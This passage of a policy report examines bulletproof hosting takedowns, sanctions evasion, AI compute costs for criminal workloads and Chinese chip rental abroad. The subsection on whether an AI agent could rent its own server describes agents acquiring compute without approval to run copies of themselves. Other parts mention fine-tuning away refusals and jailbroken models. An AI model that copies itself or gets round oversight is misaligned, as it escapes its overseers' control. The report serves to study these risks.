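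An analyst at Silent Push was less hopeful, predicting in CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers* that Media Land would stay online until the two networks connecting it to the rest of the internet cut it off. One was Russian, but the other was a British company, so a British order could reach at least half of Media Land's connectivity.

Five months later the service was still running, according to Intel 471. In late April 2026, a customer complained on a criminal forum that Yalishanda's fast-flux service had been down for several days, and the forum banned him. Intel 471 found a Russian court record, dated 30 April, of Volosovik's appeal against house arrest in a payment fraud case. Russian authorities had now acted against leaders of both Aeza and Media Land, but over a drug marketplace and financial crime, not ransomware attacks on foreigners.

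The EU sanctioned Volosovik, Media Land and a sister company on 13 July. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *New EU sanctions crucial step in international fight against cybercrime* (2026) says the sanctions are meant to make it harder for criminals to continue and to disrupt their business model. On 14 July, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Volosovik and two colleagues. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reported that the charges involve attacks on banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, with losses of more than $62 million.

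The grand jury had issued the indictment in 2024. Prosecutors often keep charges secret in the hope that a suspect will travel to a country that will arrest them. Russia does not extradite its own citizens, so once the charges are public, they mainly limit where the three can go. The State Department also offered $10 million for information about them, which gives their associates a reason to talk.

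### What happened to Media Land's customers

Volosovik's disappearance let Intel 471 measure what happens when a host loses its operator but keeps its servers. The firm took 2,240 customer domains that were active on his fast-flux service in April 2026 and checked which were still active in June. In April, these domains used 179 IP addresses on front-end machines that Volosovik rented from 19 hosting companies.

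| Status in June 2026 | Domains | Share of the April total |
|---|---|---|
| Active on infrastructure known to be Yalishanda's | 1,156 | 51.6% |
| Active elsewhere | 283 | 12.6% |
| No longer active | 801 | 35.8% |

Intel 471 concludes that about 80% of the infrastructure and customer domains remained operational. This overstates the result for domains, because the 1,156 domains behind that figure are 80% of the 1,439 that survived but only about 52% of the 2,240 that Intel 471 started with.

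Even the lower figure does not isolate the effect of the operator's absence, because Intel 471 did not track a similar set of domains on an undisturbed host. Criminals often abandon domains, especially those used for phishing. If 20% of the domains would have lapsed between April and June anyway, 1,792 would have remained, and the disruption would account for the loss of only 353, or 16% of the original total. If 36% would have lapsed anyway, the disruption would account for none of the loss.

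The count could also make the service look healthier than it was. A domain can still point to a known server after the criminal site behind it has stopped working, and customers were complaining of an outage. Tracking old domains does not show how many new customers Yalishanda failed to attract. Intel 471 also sells intelligence about these networks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the threat persists.

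The firm suggests that someone else may be running the surviving servers, or that the customers' existing arrangements may still be working without anyone in charge. Unattended servers should disappear as their rent runs out, so a count several months later could help to show which explanation is right. Removing the operator did not switch off the machines. The 19 companies that rented them out could have done so, but closing these front-end machines would still have left the hidden servers behind them running.

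### Stark Industries moves before the sanctions

Stark Industries Solutions was registered in Britain in February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It was a brand through which two Moldovan brothers sold servers from their main company, PQ.Hosting. Pro-Russian hackers used its network to flood European websites with traffic. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) uses internet registry records to reconstruct how the business prepared for EU sanctions:

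- **13 April 2025:** Most of the blocks of Russian addresses that Stark gave up pass to UFO Hosting, a Russian company founded in February.
- **8 May:** Journalists report, from a leaked document, that the EU plans to sanction the brothers.
- **13 May:** A new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, opens an account with the regional registry. Within three days it holds Stark's network number.
- **20 May:** The EU sanctions Stark and the two brothers.
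- **29 May:** PQ.Hosting announces a new name and owner, and addresses start moving to WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm.
- **24 June:** WorkTitans has its own network number.

Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective". The EU's decision mentioned PQ.Hosting several times but did not sanction it. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) describes PQ.Hosting as sanctioned, but the entries, which Recorded Future reproduces, name only Stark and the brothers.

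### Could the registry have stopped it?

The addresses had to pass through RIPE NCC, the regional registry that covers Europe. Recorded Future argues that sanctions will keep failing against hosts like Stark unless the registry steps in. A registry can refuse to record a transfer, or it can withdraw addresses, leaving their holder without a valid claim to them. Other networks then have a reason to reject the host's traffic, but they decide whether to do so.

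RIPE NCC's own database held some evidence of what was happening, because it linked the accounts of UFO Hosting, PQ Hosting Plus and WorkTitans to one email address, which Recorded Future traced to a Russian network operator. But if RIPE NCC had refused the transfer in mid-May, it would have been relying on a leaked document, before the EU had prohibited anything. By the time the sanctions took effect, the IP addresses belonged to companies that were not on the sanctions list. To prevent such a transfer lawfully, either the registry would need a rule against moving assets ahead of expected sanctions, or the EU would need to keep its plans secret.

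An upstream provider could have stopped WorkTitans with much less trouble. Its registry entry listed routes through ten networks, but according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026) it reached the wider internet only through MIRhosting, a Dutch company. If MIRhosting had disconnected it, WorkTitans would have gone offline until it arranged another connection.

### The Dutch raids of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, Dutch financial investigators arrested the men who ran WorkTitans and MIRhosting. The investigators searched three businesses and two data centres and seized more than 800 servers. Customers received a message that their data was lost and unrecoverable.

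The charge was breaking sanctions law by making economic resources available, directly or indirectly, to parties on the EU's sanctions list. The sanctions had failed to interrupt the service, but they gave Dutch prosecutors a domestic crime to investigate. Without them, prosecutors would have had to show that a Dutch company knew about particular attacks by its customers, and upstream providers routinely deny such knowledge.

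The head of MIRhosting denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. According to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026), MIRhosting says it supplied only space, power and connectivity and could not see the customer's data. It suspended service to WorkTitans around the time of the raids. The case will probably depend largely on whether the brothers still controlled or profited from the business after 20 May 2025, since a genuine sale before then would weaken the charge.

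Spamhaus found 931 new botnet controllers on Stark's network in the first half of 2026, the second-highest number on any network and about 6% of all those it detected worldwide. Stark had not been in the top 20 in the second half of 2025. Most of the 2026 period fell before the arrests, so the figure shows that the sanctions had achieved little on their own, but it doesn't measure the effect of the raids.

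### Seizing Virtualine's domain

American authorities seized the main website address of Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, on 27 October 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine had kept a customer online despite repeated notices that the customer was selling sexual images of children. The notices came from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, an American child protection organisation, and a victim's lawyer. Virtualine also advertised a plan to protect customers who became the subject of an official request by moving their servers to another shell company and switching them back on.

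Authorities can seize a domain quickly if a company that controls its registration is under their jurisdiction. An American firm runs the .net registry, so a court in Virginia could seize virtualine.net without any foreign government's consent. But the court order covered only the name, not the servers, and prosecutors acknowledged in their announcement that Virtualine was still hosting the same customer's newer website.

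The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs calculated that Virtualine, whose domain officials seized, had received almost a fifth of all the illicit money paid in 2026 to the bulletproof hosts it tracks (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). TRM Labs cautioned that losing the domain disrupts how customers find and access the service but does not show that the operator has stopped.

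The same payment records suggest that Virtualine may not need a public website for much of its income. One drug marketplace supplied nearly 44% of the direct payments TRM Labs could trace in 2026, and one sextortion scheme supplied almost 17%. Customers that large can arrange another way to contact the host. A domain seizure would be even less effective against someone who rented servers to train or run an AI model privately, because that customer does not need the public to find the servers.

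### What the Five Eyes guidance asks of network operators

The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the Netherlands published their guide, *Bulletproof Defense*, on the day that three governments sanctioned Media Land. In it, they ask internet providers and other network operators to voluntarily do some of the disruption themselves.

In their guide, CISA and its partners advise operators to start with a shared list of addresses and networks they are highly confident are malicious. Operators should build the list from public and commercial sources, compare it with their own traffic and review it regularly, since an address may pass to an innocent company. They then decide whether to block a single address, a range or a whole autonomous system. They should also record the reason for every filter and give people who think they have been wrongly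 blocked a way to complain.

Internet providers should also tell customers what they are blocking and consider letting them opt out. They can offer stricter ready-made filters to customers who want them. They should verify a new customer's identity and bank details, for example through a one-cent payment, to prevent bulletproof hosts from renting their equipment. Some criminals use email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them, so the guide suggests making the customer send a code to the provider rather than receive one.

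The most ambitious proposal is a common code of conduct under which providers would block all the malicious address ranges in an offending network for a set time, such as 90 days. They would then ask the network's operator, or its upstream provider, to confirm that the abusive customers had gone. If nothing had changed, they would block the ranges for another 90 days. Providers would write the code into their contracts and into the peering agreements under which they exchange traffic directly with other networks.

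This would put pressure on upstream companies that currently have little reason to care. In the earlier example, a lawful provider with 200,000 addresses rents 1,000 of them to a bulletproof host. If only one network blocks those 1,000 addresses, it costs the provider almost nothing. If most large networks block them for 90 days, the provider cannot easily rent them to anyone else, so it has a financial reason to evict the host. But the plan needs wide agreement, because a provider that refuses to join can keep the host as a customer and carry its traffic to every network outside the agreement.

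Stark shows the limits of existing blocklists. Spamhaus listed Stark among the networks whose traffic others should refuse, yet Stark attracted 931 new botnet controllers in six months. The lists may well have protected the companies that used them, but enough other networks still accepted Stark's traffic to make its servers worth renting.

A one-cent payment would not have exposed WorkTitans either, because it was a real Dutch company that presumably had a bank account. To catch it, a provider would have had to ask why a recruitment firm wanted thousands of internet addresses.

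### Did the business shrink or move?

Intel 471 expects displacement. It found several new services advertised after July 2025, and tentatively links two of them to Yalishanda. One of these is a fast-flux service that an alleged former reseller launched after Yalishanda's outage, promising better uptime at the same price as earlier services. The unchanged price suggests that pressure from the authorities had not raised costs much, since a newcomer should otherwise have been able to charge more. But this is only one advert, and new sellers often accept low profits to attract customers.

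Some customers moved to ordinary companies. Of the 283 domains active outside Yalishanda's known infrastructure, 84 were at Cloudflare, a large American content delivery network, and others went to companies such as Amazon and DigitalOcean. Intel 471 stresses that this does not mean the companies knowingly supported crime.

The Five Eyes agencies want such moves, though the moves can also be read as evidence that takedowns fail. Their guidance is meant to push criminals towards providers that answer complaints and legal orders. Whether that is an improvement depends on how quickly Cloudflare and the others remove the domains, which Intel 471 did not measure. A court order is at least easier to send to an American company than to a shell company in the Seychelles.

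Pressure may work by raising hosts' costs and weakening customers' trust. Bulletproof hosts can have very thin margins, as MaxiDed's accounts showed. If the 250 servers seized in November 2025 belonged to the host and cost even $1,000 each to replace, the loss would be $250,000, close to MaxiDed's surplus over seven years. Intel 471 also saw some of Yalishanda's customers say on forums that they planned to leave, possibly more because they had lost confidence in him than because of the outage. Another long-established host stopped advertising openly in mid-2025. Intel 471 could not establish why, but a host that accepts only referred customers will find it harder to grow.

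A better test would compare hosts that authorities disrupted with similar hosts they left alone, before and after each action. Spamhaus' counts come closest, since they cover many networks over the same periods. Spamhaus supplies blocklists and so has a commercial interest, but it did not collect the figures to evaluate takedowns. Its worldwide count of new botnet controllers fell by 30%, from 21,425 in the second half of 2025 to 14,952 in the first half of 2026.

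The sanctions and raids should not be credited with that fall. China alone accounted for 30% of it, and the counts at Alibaba and Tencent, which nobody had sanctioned for hosting botnets, fell by more than 60%. Aeza's count fell by only 5%, so its share of the world total rose from 1.0% to 1.4%. Virtualine's count had already fallen by 25% months before the FBI took its domain, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make the seizure look responsible for a decline that was already under way.

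## Which AI workloads a bulletproof host could carry

The cheap general-purpose servers that bulletproof hosts rent out are enough for ordinary cybercrime, but AI work usually needs AI chips. Depending on the workload, the number of chips needed ranges from one to thousands.

Workloads can be compared by how much it costs to rent the chips they need. In mid-October 2026, an index of transactions at specialist AI cloud companies put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices were higher, with a median of $3.53 across 36 listings. The table uses the $2.74 price and assumes H100s with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each. Its power figures exclude cooling and networking.

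| Workload | Chips | Memory needed | Links between servers | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trillion-parameter open-weight model | 8 | 500 GB, plus working memory | None | 10 kW | $16,000 a month |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | 1 | 35 GB, plus working memory | None | About 1 kW | About $80 a job |
| Running 1,000 agents on the trillion-parameter model | 400 | 25,000 GB, plus working memory | Ordinary | 500 kW | $800,000 a month |
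| Training a model with 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 for 90 days | Spread over all the chips | Very fast | 4 MW | $19 million |

### Running an open-weight model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory, which leaves 140 GB free.

The model needs some of that space for intermediate results about the text it is processing. If these take 70 kilobytes per token (a word or part of one), a task involving 100,000 tokens needs 7 GB, and the server can handle at most 20 such tasks at once. Often less memory is available, because developers tend to keep some parameters at higher precision. If 5% of them took 16 bits each, the model would need 575 GB and leave room for only nine tasks. Newer chips with more memory ease the problem.

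At $16,000 a month, this server costs about 90 times the median price of MaxiDed's riskiest packages, which was $174. But it would be easy to overlook. Its peak speed is about 1/12,500 of the level at which the revoked American order would have required a report. Downloading the model over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour. After that, the server mostly sends and receives text, so its traffic could look like a small website's.

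Many uses don't require such a large model. A model with 30 billion parameters needs only 15 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter and can run on a gaming computer, in which case there is no hosting company to regulate.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. A company may fine-tune a model to teach it the company's terminology, and a criminal may do so to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

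Fine-tuning every parameter of a model commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 1,120 GB, or 14 chips with 80 GB each, and a trillion-parameter model would need 200 of those chips. Leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, takes much less memory. Dettmers and colleagues showed in *QLoRA* (2023) that this method could fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single chip with 48 GB.

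Adapter training also needs little computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of examples requires 4.2 × 10^19 operations. An H100 running at the speed assumed for the EU threshold would finish in 29 hours, for about $80. Adapter training often runs less efficiently, but even at a quarter of that speed the job would cost $320. A developer could repeat it more than 200,000 times before using 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold on training compute does little to limit this kind of modification.

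### Running many agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. If each agent works with 100,000 tokens, the eight-chip server supports about 20 of them, so 1,000 agents need 50 servers. Each agent then costs about $1.10 per hour.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If each agent needed only 20,000 tokens, ten servers might be enough, though the agents could be slower. A smaller model would reduce the cost further. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound on the number of agents that could soon exist worldwide at nearly 2 billion, but only if they run on cheap models.

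Agents suit the dispersed hosting that MaxiDed's merchants used. Each server holds a complete copy of the model and doesn't need a fast link to the others, so an operator could rent 50 servers from 50 companies and lose only 2% of its agents if one company cancelled. But the servers would cost $800,000 a month, about 20 times MaxiDed's average monthly revenue, and only a state or a very profitable criminal group could keep paying that much.

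### Training a large model

Training a model at the EU's threshold takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which cost $19 million at the transaction price of $2.74 each. That is more than five times MaxiDed's revenue over seven years. The cost rises to $24.5 million at the advertised price, or to about $36 million at the transaction price if the chips run at the slower speed that Heim and colleagues assumed.

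Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes more compute. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost $190 million at the same rate, and leading developers now build on a much larger scale. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion. A gigawatt is 250 times the power of the 3,200-chip cluster.

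The chips also have to exchange results constantly. In a simple setup, training a model with 400 billion parameters produces about 800 GB of adjustments at each step. Sending them once over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take almost two hours, and a large run has many thousands of steps. Developers can reduce this traffic, including when they split a run among several sites, but ordinary rented servers are a poor substitute for a purpose-built cluster.

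Renting for short periods, which protected MaxiDed's customers from takedowns, is expensive at this scale. Cape Fear Advisors, an investment newsletter, compared published contracts for AI data centres. Customers who committed for three to six months paid about $40 million a year per megawatt, while those who committed for five years or longer paid between a quarter and just under half of that. Being able to leave a large cluster quickly would therefore at least double its price.

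### Could a bulletproof host supply the chips?

The eight H100s in a single server cost about $272,000 at their release price. That is nearly MaxiDed's entire surplus over seven years, so a bulletproof host of its size that bought them could have lost almost everything it had made in one police raid.

Reselling a server rented from a lawful company carries less risk. The customer would still lose money in a takedown, but at MaxiDed's takedown rate and typical loss of six days, the expected loss on the eight-chip server is around $600 per lease. That is some 4% of the monthly rent, the same share as for the cheap $174 package.

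The customer must also be able to find another server. The H100 listings in October came from 34 providers, whereas MaxiDed's merchants used 394 hosting companies. The sample is not a full count of the market, but AI servers are clearly harder to replace than ordinary ones. The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late 2026, and a company with idle chips has more reason to accept a customer it knows little about.

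### Would the customer need one?

Bulletproof hosts ignore complaints, but a model running privately may never cause any, because nobody outside the server can see what it is writing. A criminal who uses one to draft fraudulent messages can probably rent from an ordinary company that does not inspect its customers' work, and avoid the higher price of a bulletproof host.

A bulletproof host's protection is more valuable when outsiders can see what a server is being used for, because an ordinary provider then has a reason to cancel the lease. Victims may trace attacks to the server, or the server may run a public service that makes sexual images of real people. Or a regulator might order the host to shut down a particular model.

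An operator can also run the model separately from the program that directs an AI agent. That program needs little computing power and could run on a bulletproof virtual server of the kind MaxiDed rented out for $35 a month. It would send prompts to a model hosted elsewhere, perhaps through a stolen account, so the bulletproof host could support AI-assisted crime without owning any AI chips.

### What criminals are known to use

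Officials and security firms have documented criminal use of AI well, but they know less about which machines run the models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) about attackers who use software agents originally designed to test a client's defences. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's machines.

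The NCSC has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. Martin notes, however, that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their agents are noisy enough to detect easily, although future agents may be quieter. The agency believes good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

Open-weight models are now good enough to help attackers. An analysis on Lawfare, a national security law site, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Kimi came out in late January 2026, within about two months of the American models it was compared with. It was competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that open-weight models were approaching the leading companies'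 models in cyber ability, which gives attackers an alternative to services that monitor their customers.

Criminals may also buy finished AI tools and services. Axios found underground markets selling custom models, AI hacking services and "jailbroken" models, which no longer follow their safety rules. The security firm Sophos (2026) found adverts for voice bots, invented personas for romance fraud and synthetic profile pictures. Voice and image generators can run on one or a few chips, so these sellers don't need a large cluster. Some may have no chips and instead pass their customers' requests to a lawful company's model.

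Stolen accounts make such resale cheap, because the victim pays for the computing. *LLMjacking* (2024), by the security firm Sysdig, describes attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach models from ten AI services, and estimates that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft accused a group of using exposed customer credentials to enter AI services, altering what the services would produce, and reselling the access. A bulletproof host would struggle to compete on price with a seller who gets the computing free. But the AI company can cancel a stolen account once it notices the theft, while it can't cut off access to a model that someone has downloaded.

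AI companies' reports give a skewed view of misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can see misuse only of its own products. The most capable attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched.

There is less evidence on GPU rental with weak identity checks. Alrwais and colleagues joined reseller programmes under a false identity, but their 2017 study did not involve AI chips, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of GPU companies. It is reasonable to suspect that some of the dozens of small sellers do little to check identities, but nobody knows how many.

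### Do bulletproof hosts offer AI chips?

The available studies give little sign that criminals use bulletproof hosts for AI computing. Intel 471's August 2026 account of the market lists common criminal uses of these hosts, and AI computing is not among them. The prices it quotes also suggest a low-budget market. One new service charged $80 for a single domain, about 0.5% of a month's rent for the eight-chip server.

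The Telegram adverts that Ricaldi and colleagues studied are similar. Email systems appeared in 81% of the infrastructure adverts and hosting in 60%, and many adverts offered both. The researchers first sorted 500 messages into 48 subcategories, none of which was for AI chips, and needed no new categories when they read another 300.

This does not rule out a small trade. If one message in 500 had advertised AI chips, a random sample of 800 would have missed them all about one time in five. The researchers could also have counted a GPU server as ordinary hosting. Their data end in March 2025, before much of the recent improvement in open-weight models.

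Even a clear advert for bulletproof AI chips would be weak evidence that the seller has them, since the seller might be reselling access to someone else's chips or might plan to take the deposit and deliver nothing. Customer records like those police seized from MaxiDed would settle the question, as would a test purchase, but there is no public example of either for AI chips.

### Falling costs

The small workloads can do more each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model scored as well for $0.0004 a question.

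If the 13-fold rate applied to work that now takes a $16,000-a-month server, the same work would cost about $1,200 a month after one year and $95 after two, which is less than MaxiDed's riskiest packages. The price of computing has fallen much more slowly, so most of the saving must come from smaller, more efficient models and from competition between sellers. A task that needs eight chips today may therefore need only part of one later.

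This projection is probably too steep. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. The OpenAI models in their example are not open-weight, so nobody can legally download them and run them on another company's server. A bulletproof host has to wait for an open-weight model of similar quality, though Lawfare's evidence suggests the wait can be short.

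Large training runs do not get cheaper at the same rate. A 10^25 FLOP run requires a fixed number of operations, so its cost falls only as fast as the price of computing. Bulletproof hosts are unlikely to afford one soon. But developers can train increasingly capable models with less compute than that, which is why Sastry and colleagues expect any compute threshold to need revision.

### Could an AI agent rent its own server?

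Some researchers worry that an AI agent could acquire computing power without a person's approval and use it to run copies of itself. It would have to get money, open an account, pass any identity checks, install a model and keep the server running. An agent built on a company's secret model would also have to steal the parameters, while one built on an open-weight model could download them.

Researchers have tested these steps separately under controlled conditions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) tested four simple agents on 12 relevant tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in nine when only the hardest versions were counted.

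The models tested in *RepliBench* could start servers at cloud companies, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. *RepliBench* concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of copying themselves. Models have improved greatly since, so these failures are poor evidence of what current models cannot do. But a model that succeeds at each task separately might still fail at the whole sequence, because one mistake with a payment or a password could end the attempt.

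Identity checks were one of the remaining obstacles. A host that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't verify its customers would remove them, and a human accomplice could get around them by opening an account at an ordinary company. The agent would still have to pay about $66 a day for a single chip or about $530 for an eight-chip server, so it would need a steady income from work or crime, or access to somebody else's account. The income it needs will fall as the cost of a given level of ability falls.

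## Moving AI work to another country by lawful means

A developer that needs thousands of linked chips can rent them openly from a company in a country where American export rules let that company buy them. This is a better option than a bulletproof host. Chinese developers have rented chips this way on a large scale, and the rules mostly permitted it until November 2026.

### How cross-border rental works

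ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Nvidia could not lawfully ship these chips to China, but ByteDance could use them through a chain of other companies:

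| Part of the deal | Company | Rules that applied before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips and servers | Nvidia and Aivres, both in California | US export law, though shipments to Malaysia typically needed no licence |
| Owning and running the servers | Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm with a Cayman Islands holding company | US export law if it moved or resold them; Malaysian permits for sending American AI chips abroad |
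| Housing the servers | A data centre in Malaysia | Malaysian planning, power and trade law |
| Using the servers | ByteDance, which has its headquarters in China | Chinese law; no US licence for ordinary remote use |

ByteDance's engineers would log in over the internet. The company wanted the chips for research outside China and for its customers abroad.

This is far more hardware than is needed to reach the EU's threshold. If each B200 sustains twice the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the cluster could perform 10^25 operations in about four days and 10^26 in about 40 days.

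The servers would cost about $2.5 billion, while Aolani told the Journal it was operating with roughly $100 million of hardware. The Tom's Hardware article *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* says it was unclear who was financing the expansion.

### Why logging in was not an export

The first American controls restricted where a seller could send a chip, which left Chinese companies free to buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. ByteDance's Singapore office, for example, cannot buy these chips unless the seller has a licence. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces the history of this rule.

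Aolani could order the chips because it has no Chinese parent. It keeps possession of them in Malaysia, and ByteDance receives only the results of the computation. The export rules covered the movement of goods, and no goods move in an ordinary rental.

There was a narrow exception. In a policy statement, BIS (2025), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips for training a Chinese customer's model if the company knew the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS added that companies may not deliberately avoid finding out. But a cloud company that rents chips to the maker of a video app will rarely know that a model will be used this way, even if the customer later passes it to someone else.

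BIS also told chip sellers which customers to check more closely. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, these include data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. The 3,200-chip cluster from the earlier example needs about 4 megawatts, so it would fit in a data centre too small to trigger these checks.

The US government has since moved to close the gap. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a November 2026 rule requires licences for large overseas data centres serving Chinese companies.

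### What Chinese developers have rented

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. TechSpot summarises the report, whose unnamed sources described a steady shift abroad since that April, when Washington tightened controls on a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Later reports give some idea of the volumes:

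| Developer and location | Reported volume | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia | H100 servers since February 2025; about 36,000 B200s planned | Unnamed sources; Nvidia and Aolani defended the arrangement on the record |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200s under discussion | Unnamed sources |
| Alibaba, outside China | 1,055 systems in two contract entries | Internal documents that Reuters reviewed |
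| Alibaba, Indonesia | 625 systems, for about $340 million | The same documents |

AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes documents from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. The documents cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, appears in them as a major customer.

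*US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites company records showing that Apex paid up to nearly $474 million of the price in advance in June 2024. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit, which is standard for young cloud companies that wait for a guaranteed customer before buying hardware.

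Later deposits may have been large enough to cover the full price of the machines. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists deposits from March 2025 of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million per system. That July, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order for 249 systems with newer Nvidia chips at about $3.2 million each. The systems may not be comparable, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through. But if Apex did pay these deposits, Alibaba was financing hardware that another company owned.

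Speedmatrix had also pledged specified IT and network equipment to Apex as security, which gave Apex a claim on it, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Aolani, by contrast, says that its customers have no claims over its chips. A pledge does not make the lender an owner, but if Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had taken controlled chips, Apex would presumably have needed an American licence. Apex's ultimate parent, Alibaba, is registered in the Cayman Islands, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026), but the rule is based on the location of a company's headquarters, and Alibaba's are in China.

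None of this establishes that Alibaba broke the law. The documents do not identify the final users or show any hardware reaching China. The New York Times, citing five unnamed people, reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data centre built by the conglomerate YTL. Two of the five also said that chips meant for such data centres were sometimes smuggled into China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*). YTL Power says it complies with Malaysian law and American trade controls (SoyaCincau, 2026, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*).

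The United States put Apex on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, citing a risk of diversion. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing. The listing is weak evidence of guilt, because BIS said in a 2025 statement that it could list foreign companies that had violated no export rule.

### What attracts data centres?

Chinese developers go abroad for chips they cannot buy at home, but companies also put data centres abroad for reasons largely unrelated to export controls. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists cheap energy, quick permits and grid connections, subsidies, and investment from Gulf states. Training can be done almost anywhere because no user is waiting for an answer, while inference often works better close to its users. Google's charitable arm funds the Brookings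 project, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments allow data centres.

Getting power quickly can be worth more than cheap land. One agreement in Megaspeed's records would have secured 96 megawatts of space from YTL for seven years for $897 million, or about $9.3 million per megawatt. By comparison, Jensen Huang has put the cost of building and equipping a megawatt at about $50 million. If a $2.5 billion cluster has a useful life of five years, each month it waits for a power connection wastes about $42 million. A country that can connect it six months sooner saves the owner about $250 million.

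Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, gained data centre business because Singapore stopped approving most new data centres between 2019 and 2022 over their heavy use of land and electricity. Alibaba Cloud opened two data centres of its own in Johor in June 2026, partly to serve overflow demand from Singapore, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026).

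The industry is now important enough to Malaysia that the government has reason to protect it. In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved data centre and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion), about a third of all approved investment. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the United States was the largest foreign investor in the country.

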